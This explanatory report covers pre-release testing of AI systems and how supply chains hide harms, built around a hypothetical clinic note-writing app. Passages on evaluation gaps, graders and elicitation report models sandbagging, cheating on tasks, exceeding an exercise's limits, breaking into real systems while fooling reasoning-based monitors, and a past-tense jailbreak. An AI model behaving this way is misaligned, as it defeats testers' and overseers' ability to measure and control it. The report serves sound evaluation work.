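# Testing AI systems before release, and why tests miss harms further down the supply chain

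## What is tested before release, and how AI products depend on one another

Developers test artificial intelligence (AI) systems before release to find out what the systems can do, how they misbehave and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Pre-deployment testing covers all such checks made before the intended users get the system, from automatic scoring on thousands of questions to a trial with a small group of people. But few AI products come from a single organization. A company that sells an AI tool to hospitals or law firms has usually licensed the underlying model from someone else and bought other parts elsewhere, and the people who tested the model may never have heard of the tool.

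### How a model becomes a product

Most current AI products are built around a language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on a vast amount of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with contributions from more than 100 experts, divides the development of these models into stages. The most expensive is pre-training. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that determine its output) to make it better at predicting the next word. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result, called a base model, contains a great deal of general information but makes a poor assistant.

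Post-training improves a base model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) outlines the procedure for ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI rates them for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them, and an update makes highly rated answers more likely. The choice of ratings and the weight given to each shape how the finished model behaves.

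The original developer or a customer can then train the model further on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a task, which is called fine-tuning. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) cites two firms that fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data. In such arrangements, the model's owner also supplies the computing power, while the customer supplies the data and knowledge of the field.

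A model is only one part of an AI product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and software that screens what goes in and out. Any part that shapes a system's behavior is a component, including the model, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, filters, memory and sources of documents. Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that the boundaries between components depend on one's role. A developer who plugs in a content-moderation service sees a single component, while the company that runs it sees a model, several filters and a review queue. Each test result should therefore be labeled with what was tested, because it may hold for the model but not for the system around it.

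### The main kinds of test

An evaluation is a defined test, with inputs, a procedure and a scoring rule. Not every check is so formal. The list that OpenAI published of its own checks gives a fair idea of the usual range:

- Automated evaluations run the model through fixed sets of questions or tasks and score the answers; a benchmark is a standardized evaluation that allows comparison between systems.
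- Expert trials put the model in front of experienced people who talk to it at length and judge how it behaves, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks".
- Red teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or by software, to make the system fail or cause harm.
- Dangerous-capability tests ask whether the model could help someone do severe damage, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon.
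- Small user trials give a new version to a few users and compare their ratings and habits with those of people on the old one.

In the process OpenAI described in May 2025, the safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (the confident statement of something false) more to track progress, and it could release a model that did badly on them.

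### Who does the testing

Developers do much of this testing themselves, and they have by far the best access. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) sort testers by how much of a system they can see. A developer's own staff can inspect the model's internals and its training data. Outside firms under contract typically get documents and controlled access. Academic researchers and civil society groups can usually only send inputs to a released product and study the outputs. Their one advantage is that they see behavior in ordinary use that a laboratory test may never trigger.

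Outside evaluators have also tended to get access late. Apollo Research (2026), in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, objects that until recently they often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release, when the company may already have been using it internally for a long time. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it was moving toward working as an evaluator inside a developer. But developers have partly conceded the point. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Altman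 promised. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about the state of the science and the independence of the field.

Governments also test models, mostly at the developers' invitation. The UK founded its AI Security Institute in November 2023, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before release. However, the institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model. It does not ask for that power, and says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) that it does not want to impose requirements on developers.

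Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News in November 2026, reports that the White House had drawn the center's officials into reporting informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about their independence. ABC News's version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), describes a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. A presidential order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release, according to CBS News in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The accompanying testing framework is voluntary. The White House finalized it in August 2026 but still had not published it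 in September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### One product, several suppliers

An AI supply chain is the network of organizations, models, datasets, tools and services that produces an AI product. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025), which models these networks as graphs, gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarizes doctors' visits. One organization trains a language model, and a second, the app developer, fine-tunes it on data from two unrelated hospitals. Suppose the developer also buys a filter to block unsuitable text and, from a different company, a records tool to write the finished note into the patient's file. A clinic subscribes to the app. After a doctor talks with a patient, the model drafts a note, the filter screens it, the doctor glances over it and the records tool files it. Six months later,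 a specialist elsewhere reads the note and decides on a treatment.

The model developer is upstream of the app company, the clinic, the specialist and the patient, who are downstream because they depend on what it supplies. The app company is a downstream developer, meaning that it builds its product on a model someone else made. Hopkins and colleagues regard this division of labor as a sign of a maturing industry, since it cuts costs and lets each firm specialize. But they worry that the parts do not stay separate once joined. Fine-tuning blends the hospitals' data into the model so thoroughly that nobody can tell from the result where each trait came from. The app developer also depends on decisions it does not make. If the model developer issues an update that changes how the model abbreviates drug names, the app changes too, and the app developer may be unable to undo the effect.

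Neumann and Singh observe that each party typically sees and controls only the components it manages. For the clinic, the division is roughly as follows.

| Party | Can see and test | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The base model, its training data and its test results | The app's instructions, the hospital data, the clinic's patients |
| Hospitals | The data they hand over | What the model learns from it |
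| App developer | The fine-tuned model and the assembled app, on sample visits | The base model's training data, the inside of the filter and the records tool |
| Filter supplier | The filter, on its own examples | The notes the filter will meet in practice |
| Records-tool supplier | Whether a note reaches the right file intact | Whether the note is true |
| Clinic | Real visits, doctors' corrections, mistakes in care | How the suppliers trained and tested their parts |
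| Outside evaluator | Whatever the company that admits it agrees to show | Most of what happens at the clinic |

The app developer is best placed to test the whole system and can test much of it, but it works with sample visits and cannot observe how tired doctors use the notes. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that the firms that adapt a model for the setting where harm occurs are often smaller and technically weaker than the firm that made it. Users may understand the system's limits least of anyone, even though they know best what they rely on it for.

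It would help if companies and users along the chain shared more information. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, sets out what they would need to share. The clinic needs to hear when anyone changes the model or a safety filter, and needs enough detail about the configuration to confirm that the system it has today is the one it tried out last month. The model developer needs reports of failures that its own tests did not cover. The law provides for some of this. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes the flow of information that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems that contain another company's general-purpose model. The model's provider publishes a summary and gives the downstream provider specified information about the model. The downstream provider delivers the application with instructions for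 use, and the organization that uses it must be able to explain its decisions to the people they affect. Anything the model's provider leaves out is missing from every later step, unless a contract between the parties covers it.

### Where downstream harm comes from

Suppose that a note from the clinic's app leads to a bad outcome. The tested model may have made an error, for instance by inventing an allergy that the patient never mentioned. The model developer could have tested for that kind of error before release, but might still have missed it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. Automated evaluations had generally looked good and users in a small trial had liked the update; only some expert testers had found that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the rollout.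 Bengio and colleagues also note that the same few models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a flaw in one can appear in every product that depends on it.

In other cases the model was sound when its developer tested it, but someone later changed it or combined it with something else. Fine-tuning on hospital data might teach the model to leave out the hedges that doctors find tedious. Or the filter, which was designed for public chat services, might delete a sentence about suicidal thoughts, and the records tool would then file a note without it. Each part works as its supplier promised. This is called a compositional failure, because it appears only when components that are each safe alone work together. Neumann and Singh imagine a similar sequence in a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes of feeling overwhelmed, a database adds recent messages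 about deadlines and late nights, and a third-party service classifies the whole as a crisis, which leads to a formal report about a moment of stress. The classifier is not solely to blame, because another component assembled the context it classified, and a test of the classifier by itself would not have included that context.

Harm can also come from ordinary use, even when every component works. Suppose the app makes notes so quick to write that doctors send four pages where they used to send one. The clinic saves time, but a specialist elsewhere, who never chose the product, misses the one important line. No test of the model's answers would show this, because the harm comes from the amount of text sent to someone outside the clinic. The incentive to look for such harm is also weak because, as Bengio and colleagues argue, a product's maker has less reason to spend money on prevention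 when the harm from the product falls on third parties.

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that when a downstream system treats groups unequally, it is often unclear whether the fault lies in the original model, a later modification or misuse. The paper recommends that model providers disclose who supplies whom, so that investigators at least know where to ask.

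### AI supply chains and AI in supply chains

"Supply chain" has an older meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish AI supply chains, through which organizations develop and distribute AI systems, from AI in supply chains, the use of AI to run the delivery of other goods. The clinic's app has an AI supply chain, while a drug wholesaler that forecasts orders with a model is using AI in the supply chain for medicines. The two can interact. If the app's notes lead doctors to favor one antibiotic, the wholesaler's forecast will reflect the change, and a pharmacy that has never dealt with the app developer may run short.

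### The evaluation gap

Tests before release would be unreliable even if one company made every component itself. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's performance in these tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world. The tests tend to overstate usefulness, and the researchers fear that they will miss harmful abilities. They give several reasons for the gap, based on evidence from before December 2025.

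Many tests do not measure what their names suggest. A multiple-choice exam in medicine may reward shortcuts, and a model trained on the exam questions can repeat the answers from memory. In experiments, models have also performed below their ability when tested. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, which is called evaluation awareness.

Even a valid benchmark score can be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models' error rate rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the errors included unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. An app developer who wanted a kinder tone for patients could make the same change and see no sign of the problem in the benchmark scores.

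Finally, nobody can predict everything users will do. For example, researchers got past the safety training of some models by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

The supply chain widens the gap because what is tested is no longer what people use. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most current assessments examine isolated models, and tests with a representative number of human participants are rare. Combining good results for separate parts, such as a strong model, a reliable source of documents and a careful professional who checks the output, can mislead. As Reynolds shows, evidence for each step of an argument is not evidence for the whole unless each study starts from what the previous one established. Sellers of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations on the grounds that the tools drew their answers from retrieved documents.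 When researchers later tested the finished tools, they found hallucinations on more than 17 percent of queries.

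## Choosing what the tests must cover

It makes more sense for a team testing the clinic's note-writing app to start with what the clinic needs to know than with whatever benchmarks are available. Starting with the benchmarks would give the team scores but little idea of what they mean for the clinic. The team first states the claim that the tests must support, maps who builds on the system and whom it affects, and lists the ways it could harm them. For each harm, the team then writes a test or records that none exists.

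### Stating the claim

"The app is safe" is too vague to test. Safety engineers would instead write an assurance case, in which an organization makes bounded claims about a system and backs each one with specified evidence. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which draws lessons for AI from industrial disasters, adds that the organization can name the people who make, challenge and revise the claims.

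A bounded claim about the clinic's app might be that, in adult visits held in English where the doctor reads the note before filing it, at most one note in a thousand omits or invents an allergy. From this, the testers know which visits to sample, what to count, and that a doctor has to take part in the trial. They can also see what the claim leaves out, such as children, visits through an interpreter, and doctors who sign without reading.

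The claim has to include the setting because evidence from another setting may not apply. When Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. But the airliner's version differed in important ways, nobody told the pilots, and two fatal crashes followed. An app developer who relies on the base model's score on a medical exam makes the same kind of argument.

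### Drawing the supply chain

Hopkins and colleagues model an AI supply chain as a directed graph G = (V, E). Each node in V is a component labeled with the organization that owns it, and each edge in E is an arrow from one component to another that depends directly on it. If an arrow leads from A to B, A is a parent of B. B's ancestors are its parents, their parents and so on, and B is a descendant of each of them. The paper restricts nodes to models and datasets, but a map for testing a product also needs tools and people.

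For the clinic, the graph starts with the web text that the model developer collected. An arrow runs from the web text to the base model, and arrows from the base model and the two hospitals' datasets run to the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model feeds the filter, the filter feeds the doctor's screen, and the doctor passes the note to the records tool, which puts it in the patient's file. From the file, arrows run to the specialist and to anyone else who reads it, perhaps an insurer. As far as the app developer knows, the web text and the hospital data are unrelated.

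Test data may overlap with a model's training data in ways the app developer can't see. Hopkins and colleagues call links between ancestors that lie too far upstream for a developer to see "hidden interactions". Suppose a hospital once published anonymized notes, and the model developer collected them along with the rest of the web. If the app developer now sets aside some of that hospital's notes for testing, the model may already have trained on them, which would inflate its score. The app developer should find out whether notes from any test visit could have reached the model by another route.

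Another property of the graph is dispersed control, which exists at a component when a change to one of its ancestors has effects that the component's developer cannot reverse by changing the component. One example is the update that changes how the model abbreviates drug names. Such an update raises two questions for the test plan: which tests must the app developer repeat, and can the app stay on the old version if those tests fail?

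A graph may also contain a cycle, a path of arrows that returns to its starting point. Hopkins and colleagues describe a language model whose articles become training data for its next version, which makes text more uniform. If one of the hospitals adopts the app, notes that the app wrote will enter the next batch of fine-tuning data, and the model will learn to imitate omissions that doctors overlooked. To test for this, the developer can retrain a trial copy on app-written notes and see whether omissions become more common.

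Explanations of an AI system's decisions can also become less accurate as the supply chain gets longer. Hopkins and colleagues studied what happens when a company must explain a decision but can examine only its own model and must rely on its suppliers' explanations of the rest. For a straight chain of d models, they proved that the expected squared error in the final explanation is at most C^(d−1) times the error at the top of the chain, plus a further amount that accumulates with every link. C is a constant that depends on the models and on the noise in each explanation. When C exceeds 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain. In simulations with small neural networks, the explanations were further from the true ones when chains were longer, and people who followed them would have had to change more about themselves to reverse a decision. The app developer could check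 for this by altering a recording and seeing whether the app's stated reasons still match its behavior.

### Who and what gets left out

A graph of components has no obvious place for people who neither build nor use the product. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) gives the example of an academic whom students rate on a website. In the clinic, such a person might be a relative whose illness comes up during a visit and is recorded in someone else's file. Later uses are also hard to foresee. For example, developers built generic sentiment classifiers to assess product reviews, and others later used them to predict suicidal intent.

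The phrase "failure of imagination" comes from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who meant a picture of the future too limited to capture what happens. Boyarskaya and colleagues looked for such failures in the impact statements of 35 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in the first year it required them. Some researchers equated benefits with benefits to companies or governments, and harm with war or mass disaster. Others left responsibility to whichever engineers might misuse their method. In one statement, the researchers acknowledged that their method might fail in extreme cases but ruled out any negative consequence for society. The sample is small and covers researchers rather than product teams. However, *Farsight* (2024), a study of 42 people at Google who were building prototypes with language models, found a similar habit. Before they had any help, most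 started with how the feature could malfunction and seldom with the people who would use it.

Boyarskaya and colleagues also cite a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1982: while a technology is easy to change, nobody can foresee its consequences, and by the time they are clear, changing it has become expensive. Listing harms before release is an attempt to foresee them while the system is still easy to change, but the list will never be complete.

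### Ways of listing harms

The quickest method is a checklist, usually based on a taxonomy of known harms. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends taxonomies as a starting point. Boyarskaya and colleagues object that checklists tend to be too general for any particular product and may even narrow the harms people imagine. Records of past incidents are more concrete. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that matches a new product with the most relevant of 2,034 incidents. The 21 people who tried it said it lacked some considerations, including vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and how a risk spreads, so the researchers added 13 features.

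A fault tree starts with one bad outcome and works backward through its causes. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. Analysts join the causes with "and" and "or" until they reach basic events, then look for the smallest combinations of those events that would produce the outcome. For the clinic, the outcome might be that a patient receives a drug to which they are allergic. This happens only if the note omits the allergy and nobody notices. The note may omit it because the microphone missed the word, the model dropped it, or the filter deleted it. The method is precise, but it covers only outcomes somebody has already thought of.

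Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes in the opposite direction. Analysts start with each component or step and list the ways it could fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to set priorities. A dropped allergy with scores of 9, 3 and 8 would get 216.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines how people and machines control one another. Analysts name the losses they want to avoid and draw who gives instructions to whom and what feedback comes back. They then consider what would happen if each instruction were missing, wrong or badly timed. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image product for artists. Both methods showed that a filter for non-English text might delete new English words, many of which come from marginalized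 groups. STPA also revealed possible problems between teams, such as the responsible-AI team sending its filtering requirements to the product team too late. At the clinic, STPA might show that doctors hear about an update only after using it for a week.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly confident that they have found every significant risk. But a systematic method covers only what the analysts include in their diagram of the system, and Rismani and colleagues warn that changing the scope can drastically change the results.

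Open exploration depends less on how the analysts themselves understand the system. In *DisaBench* (2026), professional red-teamers and people with disabilities tried out several AI models together, and more than 100 people with disabilities took part in five workshops. The group started without an existing taxonomy and kept a category of harm only if testers could observe it in the models' output and the people affected found it meaningful, so every category came with something to test.

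Companies often consult people too late and for the wrong reasons. Kroll and colleagues cite research on the US AI industry which found that companies usually began consulting late in development, mostly gathered concerns that were commercially useful, and rarely included affected people who were not users.

### Which methods find more harms

The most direct comparison of the methods predates today's AI products. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner trained 21 students in three of them and had the students analyze train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The students wrote safety requirements, which state what the software must do to prevent accidents.

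| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA found the most requirements but took the longest. Per hour of work, it found about 23 percent of them, nearly the same as FMEA's rate of about 21 percent. The scores also come from only nine group reports by near-beginners.

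For AI products, the evidence favors brainstorming with some structure. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia ran ten workshops with 54 people for *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026). Some teams imagined the product in everyday use and repeatedly considered what would happen next. Others worked through what one affected person would see, hear, think and feel. When the product was a companion chatbot, both approaches clearly beat free-form brainstorming.

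Teams with an AI assistant came up with 48 percent more ideas about the chatbot, but most of the extra ideas were benefits and remedies. The number of risks rose only from 80 to 96. For a tool that allocates kidneys to transplant patients, the number of risks rose from 42 to 46. The AI's suggestions were mostly about the model's abilities, while people thought more about long-term effects and effects on wider systems.

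Participants in the Google study listed about four more harms with Farsight, a tool that suggests uses, affected people and harms, than with a written guide and taxonomy. This count includes harms that the AI wrote and participants only selected. Raters found the extra harms about as likely and severe as the others, but they agreed with one another so little that their scores provide almost no evidence. Stronger evidence is that people who had used Farsight later found two or three more harms on their own than they had before, while those who had used the guide did not improve.

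Who takes part also affects which harms are covered. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) compared Reddit users' descriptions of harms with expert taxonomies. The users distinguished four kinds of privacy harm where a leading taxonomy has one. They also described grief over a discontinued AI companion, a harm that none of the expert taxonomies included. But they seldom mentioned harms to society at large, such as environmental damage, which the experts covered better.

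None of these studies checked its lists against harms that later occurred, so nobody can say which method best predicts real harm. Since the methods miss different things, combining two of them is probably better than perfecting one. The extra work is modest, as each analysis in the text-to-image study took its lead author 10 to 12 hours. For the clinic, a sensible pair would be an STPA of the whole chain and a few sessions with patients, doctors and specialists.

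### From harms to tests

Each harm on the list then needs a test or an explicit statement that no test exists. Part of the clinic's list might look like this:

| Possible harm | Who bears it | Test before release |
|---|---|---|
| The note invents an allergy | Patient | Run scripted visits with known facts and count the errors |
| The filter deletes a mention of suicidal thoughts | Patient, next doctor | Run sensitive visits through the assembled app and compare the draft with the filed note |
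| The doctor signs without noticing an error | Patient | Plant errors in notes during a trial on a normal working day |
| The specialist overlooks the one important line | Specialist, patient | None yet; needs a timed reading trial with outside specialists |
| The file records a relative's illness | Relative | None yet; needs a decision on what the app may keep |

Rows without a test are easy to leave out, and benchmark builders usually do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 34 percent state which risks they do not cover. Of these benchmarks, 170 test well-understood risks with triggers fixed in advance, 33 search for new forms of familiar risks, and only two search for dangers that nobody had foreseen.

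Listing risks against tests in a grid shows which risks have no test. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) did this for 40 benchmarks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Most broad categories of risk had at least one benchmark. However, none of the 40 tested whether an agent loses its safety instructions when software condenses a long conversation to save space, and none focused mainly on errors that cascade through a multi-step plan.

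### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it meets its users' needs. The app's specification might require a note to contain every drug the doctor mentioned and reach the right file within ten seconds, and testers can verify both. But a four-page note could meet the specification and still make it hard for the specialist to find what they need to know. Testers will discover this only if they give real notes to specialists.

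Kroll and colleagues describe a model for allocating care to high-risk patients that used health spending to estimate how ill each patient was. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias. The model might have passed any test of how well it predicted spending, but validating it would have meant comparing its allocations with how ill the patients were.

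Even components that pass both checks can form a dangerous system. Kroll and colleagues interpret the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident this way. The operators insisted that they had followed procedure, and investigators found no specific component that had failed. Engineers had made seemingly minor changes to parts of the control rods without keeping proper records, and the culture allowed them to run the reactor in ways its designers had not intended. In other explanations, much of the blame falls on the operators. Kroll and colleagues also say that the Soviet nuclear industry ignored design flaws in its haste to build, so a component that met its specification was not necessarily a good one.

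Investigators similarly blamed the pilots for the crash of Air France flight 447. Kroll and colleagues cite Elish's argument that the main causes lay in the interaction between the crew and the automation, which no certification covered. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognized, so only the pilots were left to blame. A doctor who signs the app's notes is in a similar position. If the claim relies on doctors to catch errors, the tests have to include doctors working at the speed the clinic expects.

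### What coverage means

Coverage is the percentage of situations in a defined set that the tests include. Readers can't interpret that percentage unless the developer also publishes the set.

Suppose the app developer lists 20 kinds of visit and tests 19 of them, for coverage of 95 percent. Each kind of visit can take place in English or through an interpreter, and all the tests were in English. If the developer counts these separately, S has 40 members and coverage falls to 47.5 percent, though the tests are the same. And if the one untested kind is the routine follow-up, which makes up half the clinic's work, the tests left out half of what the app will do.

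The experiment with the students has the same limitation. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had no complete list of safety requirements for a train door, so they divided each method's results by the combined results of all three. STPA's 44 percent is a share of that total, and it would have been 100 percent if the students had used only STPA. A danger that every group missed does not lower any method's score.

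Stating how often each situation occurs also helps. Yu and colleagues combine published test results for an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, with the frequency of topics in a collection of real conversations. The model refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 84.8 percent of those for sexual content, but sexual content came up more than 100 times as often in the conversations. Multiplying the share of requests not refused by each topic's frequency gives about 11 unrefused requests per million for self-harm and about 9,000 per million for sexual content. These figures don't measure severity, and one bad answer about self-harm may matter more than many about sexual content.

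### Signs of a poor map

A reader who was not involved in the tests can often tell from the documents that something is missing:

- The plan mentions "users" or "the healthcare sector" but names no clinic, specialist or company downstream.
- No test concerns anyone who did not choose the product.
- The graph stops at the nearest supplier, or has no arrow leading from the product's output back to its training data.
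- Every harm on the list is a wrong answer by the model. Late instructions, unread notes and overworked staff do not appear.
- Every harm has a test. This usually means that the team started with its tests and worked backward to the harms.
- The report gives a coverage figure but no list of situations.

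## Running the tests and checking that the results can be trusted

If the clinic's app invents an allergy in one scripted visit, its developer knows that it can invent allergies, but the developer learns much less from 200 scripted visits without an invented allergy. That good result holds only for those visits, with the tools and settings used and the amount of effort the testers made. The developer needs an argument that it will also hold for real patients, and most of the care in running tests goes into strengthening that argument.

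### Fixing the version and the setup

Before running any tests, the testers record the model's version, its standing instructions, the tools it can use, the number of attempts it gets and whether the filters are on. Developers keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so the version tested may differ from the one released. OpenAI explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) as well as the candidates for launch. Early checkpoints give outsiders more time, but the developer then has to repeat at least some of the tests on the version it releases.

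Developers publish their results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, covers requests that break the usage rules, "reward hacking" (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task), the safety of models that operate a computer or write code, and signs that a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend.

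A model that does well in safety tests can do worse when it is given different tools. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found that the model went along with some kinds of misuse when it clicked and typed in ordinary programs through a graphical interface, but did so much less often or never in plain text conversations. The Decoder reports that the model wrote instructions for making mustard gas in a spreadsheet. The previous model, Opus 4.5, gave similar results in the same environment. An app developer who relies on a model's good test results in conversation should therefore test again once the model can operate the records tool.

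Testers often switch safeguards off to see what the model can do without them. The clinic's sensitive visits are worth running with the filter on and off, because if a sentence disappears only when the filter is on, the developer knows to fix the filter.

### Getting the model's best performance

Tests for dangerous abilities have to establish what a model could do at its best, and getting that performance out of it is called capability elicitation. If testers ask a model in a single message for a plan to break into a computer network, a poor plan is weak evidence that it lacks the ability to break in. A real attacker would let the model run commands, read the error messages and try again, perhaps for days. Good elicitation therefore gives the model clear instructions, suitable tools, plenty of computing time and many attempts. It may also include further training so that the model does not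 refuse.

The number of attempts matters most when the user can recognize a success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92 percent chance in 50. A tester who allowed one attempt per task would correctly report 5 percent but badly underestimate what a patient attacker could achieve.

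Repeating a test can also reveal bad behavior that a single run would miss. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 43 times with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of those runs. At that rate, a single run would have had a 79 percent chance of missing the behavior, and five runs would still have had about a 31 percent chance.

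Elicitation takes time, which testers often lack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had relatively little time to test o3 and o4-mini before OpenAI released them. It expected more effort to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Scores from such short tests are best treated as a lower limit on what the model can do.

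The results of even thorough elicitation go out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. Letting models use more computing power to work through intermediate steps has brought particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software and science. Users can apply some of these techniques to a model already on the market, so a test that was accurate at release may underestimate the model's capabilities a year later, even if nobody has changed the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can repeat the test when better tools appear and restrict access if necessary. A developer that has released an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, can repeat the test but cannot withdraw the model. In both cases, it is prudent to act when a score is still somewhat below the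 dangerous level.

### What each kind of test can show

Automated evaluations are cheap enough to run after every change, and they are most useful for comparisons. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports that the model failed one test of reckless behavior 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 25.0 percent for the older Opus 4.5. Because both models took the same test, the difference between their failure rates is more informative than either rate alone.

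Red-teamers look for failures that no existing test question covers. At the clinic, one might play a patient who reads aloud a sentence worded like a command to the app, or a doctor who jokes about a diagnosis. Because red-teamers choose difficult inputs on purpose, the number of failures they find cannot show how often the app fails in ordinary use. If they find none, a reader needs to know how many people tried, for how long, and with what access.

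Different teams also try different test scenarios. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's reason for comparing results, which is that designing such scenarios involves too many choices for any single research team to explore.

| Test | What a bad result shows | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluation | The system fails on these inputs and probably on similar ones | The system handles these inputs in this setup |
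| Expert trial | Something is wrong, though perhaps not how often | Nothing struck these people in the time they had |
| Red teaming | At least one way to cause the failure exists | This team did not find a way with the access it had |
| Dangerous-capability test | The model has the ability | The testers could not bring the ability out with their tools and effort |
| Small user trial | People run into the problem in ordinary use | The problem is not both common and obvious; rare or delayed harm may remain |

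### Checking the graders

A program can check multiple-choice answers, but judging whether a clinical note is acceptable requires reading it. Paying people to read thousands of notes is expensive, so developers often use another language model as the grader, and that model also makes mistakes.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 notes contain an invented allergy. The grader catches 80 percent of the bad notes but also flags 2 percent of the sound ones. It will flag about 28 notes, of which only 8 are bad, so the apparent failure rate is 2.8 percent when the true rate is 1 percent. A developer that knows how often the grader errs can correct for it:

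true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the corrected rate of bad notes is (0.028 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 1 percent. A small error in the false-alarm rate changes this estimate a lot. If the developer believed that rate was 2.5 percent instead of 2 percent, the estimate would fall to about 0.4 percent. The grader is of little use for testing a claim of at most one bad note in a thousand unless doctors recheck every note it flags. They also need to reread a random sample of the notes it passed, because nobody can measure the catch rate from the flagged notes alone. A grader that works well on one model may misjudge a fine-tuned version of it.

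The model under test can also mislead the grader. Bengio and colleagues observe that models have become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an automated summary of METR's assessment of AI agents at four companies, 16 percent of the successes on hard tasks involved cheating. Such cheating inflates measured ability, but it also shows how the model behaves, so testers should report it and not just delete the affected runs.

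A grader that reads a model's written reasoning may share the model's mistakes. In 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic later ran new monitoring software on the records, and monitors that relied on the model's reasoning missed the most serious case. In that case, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify its actions as harming nobody. Other monitors, built to block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behavior.

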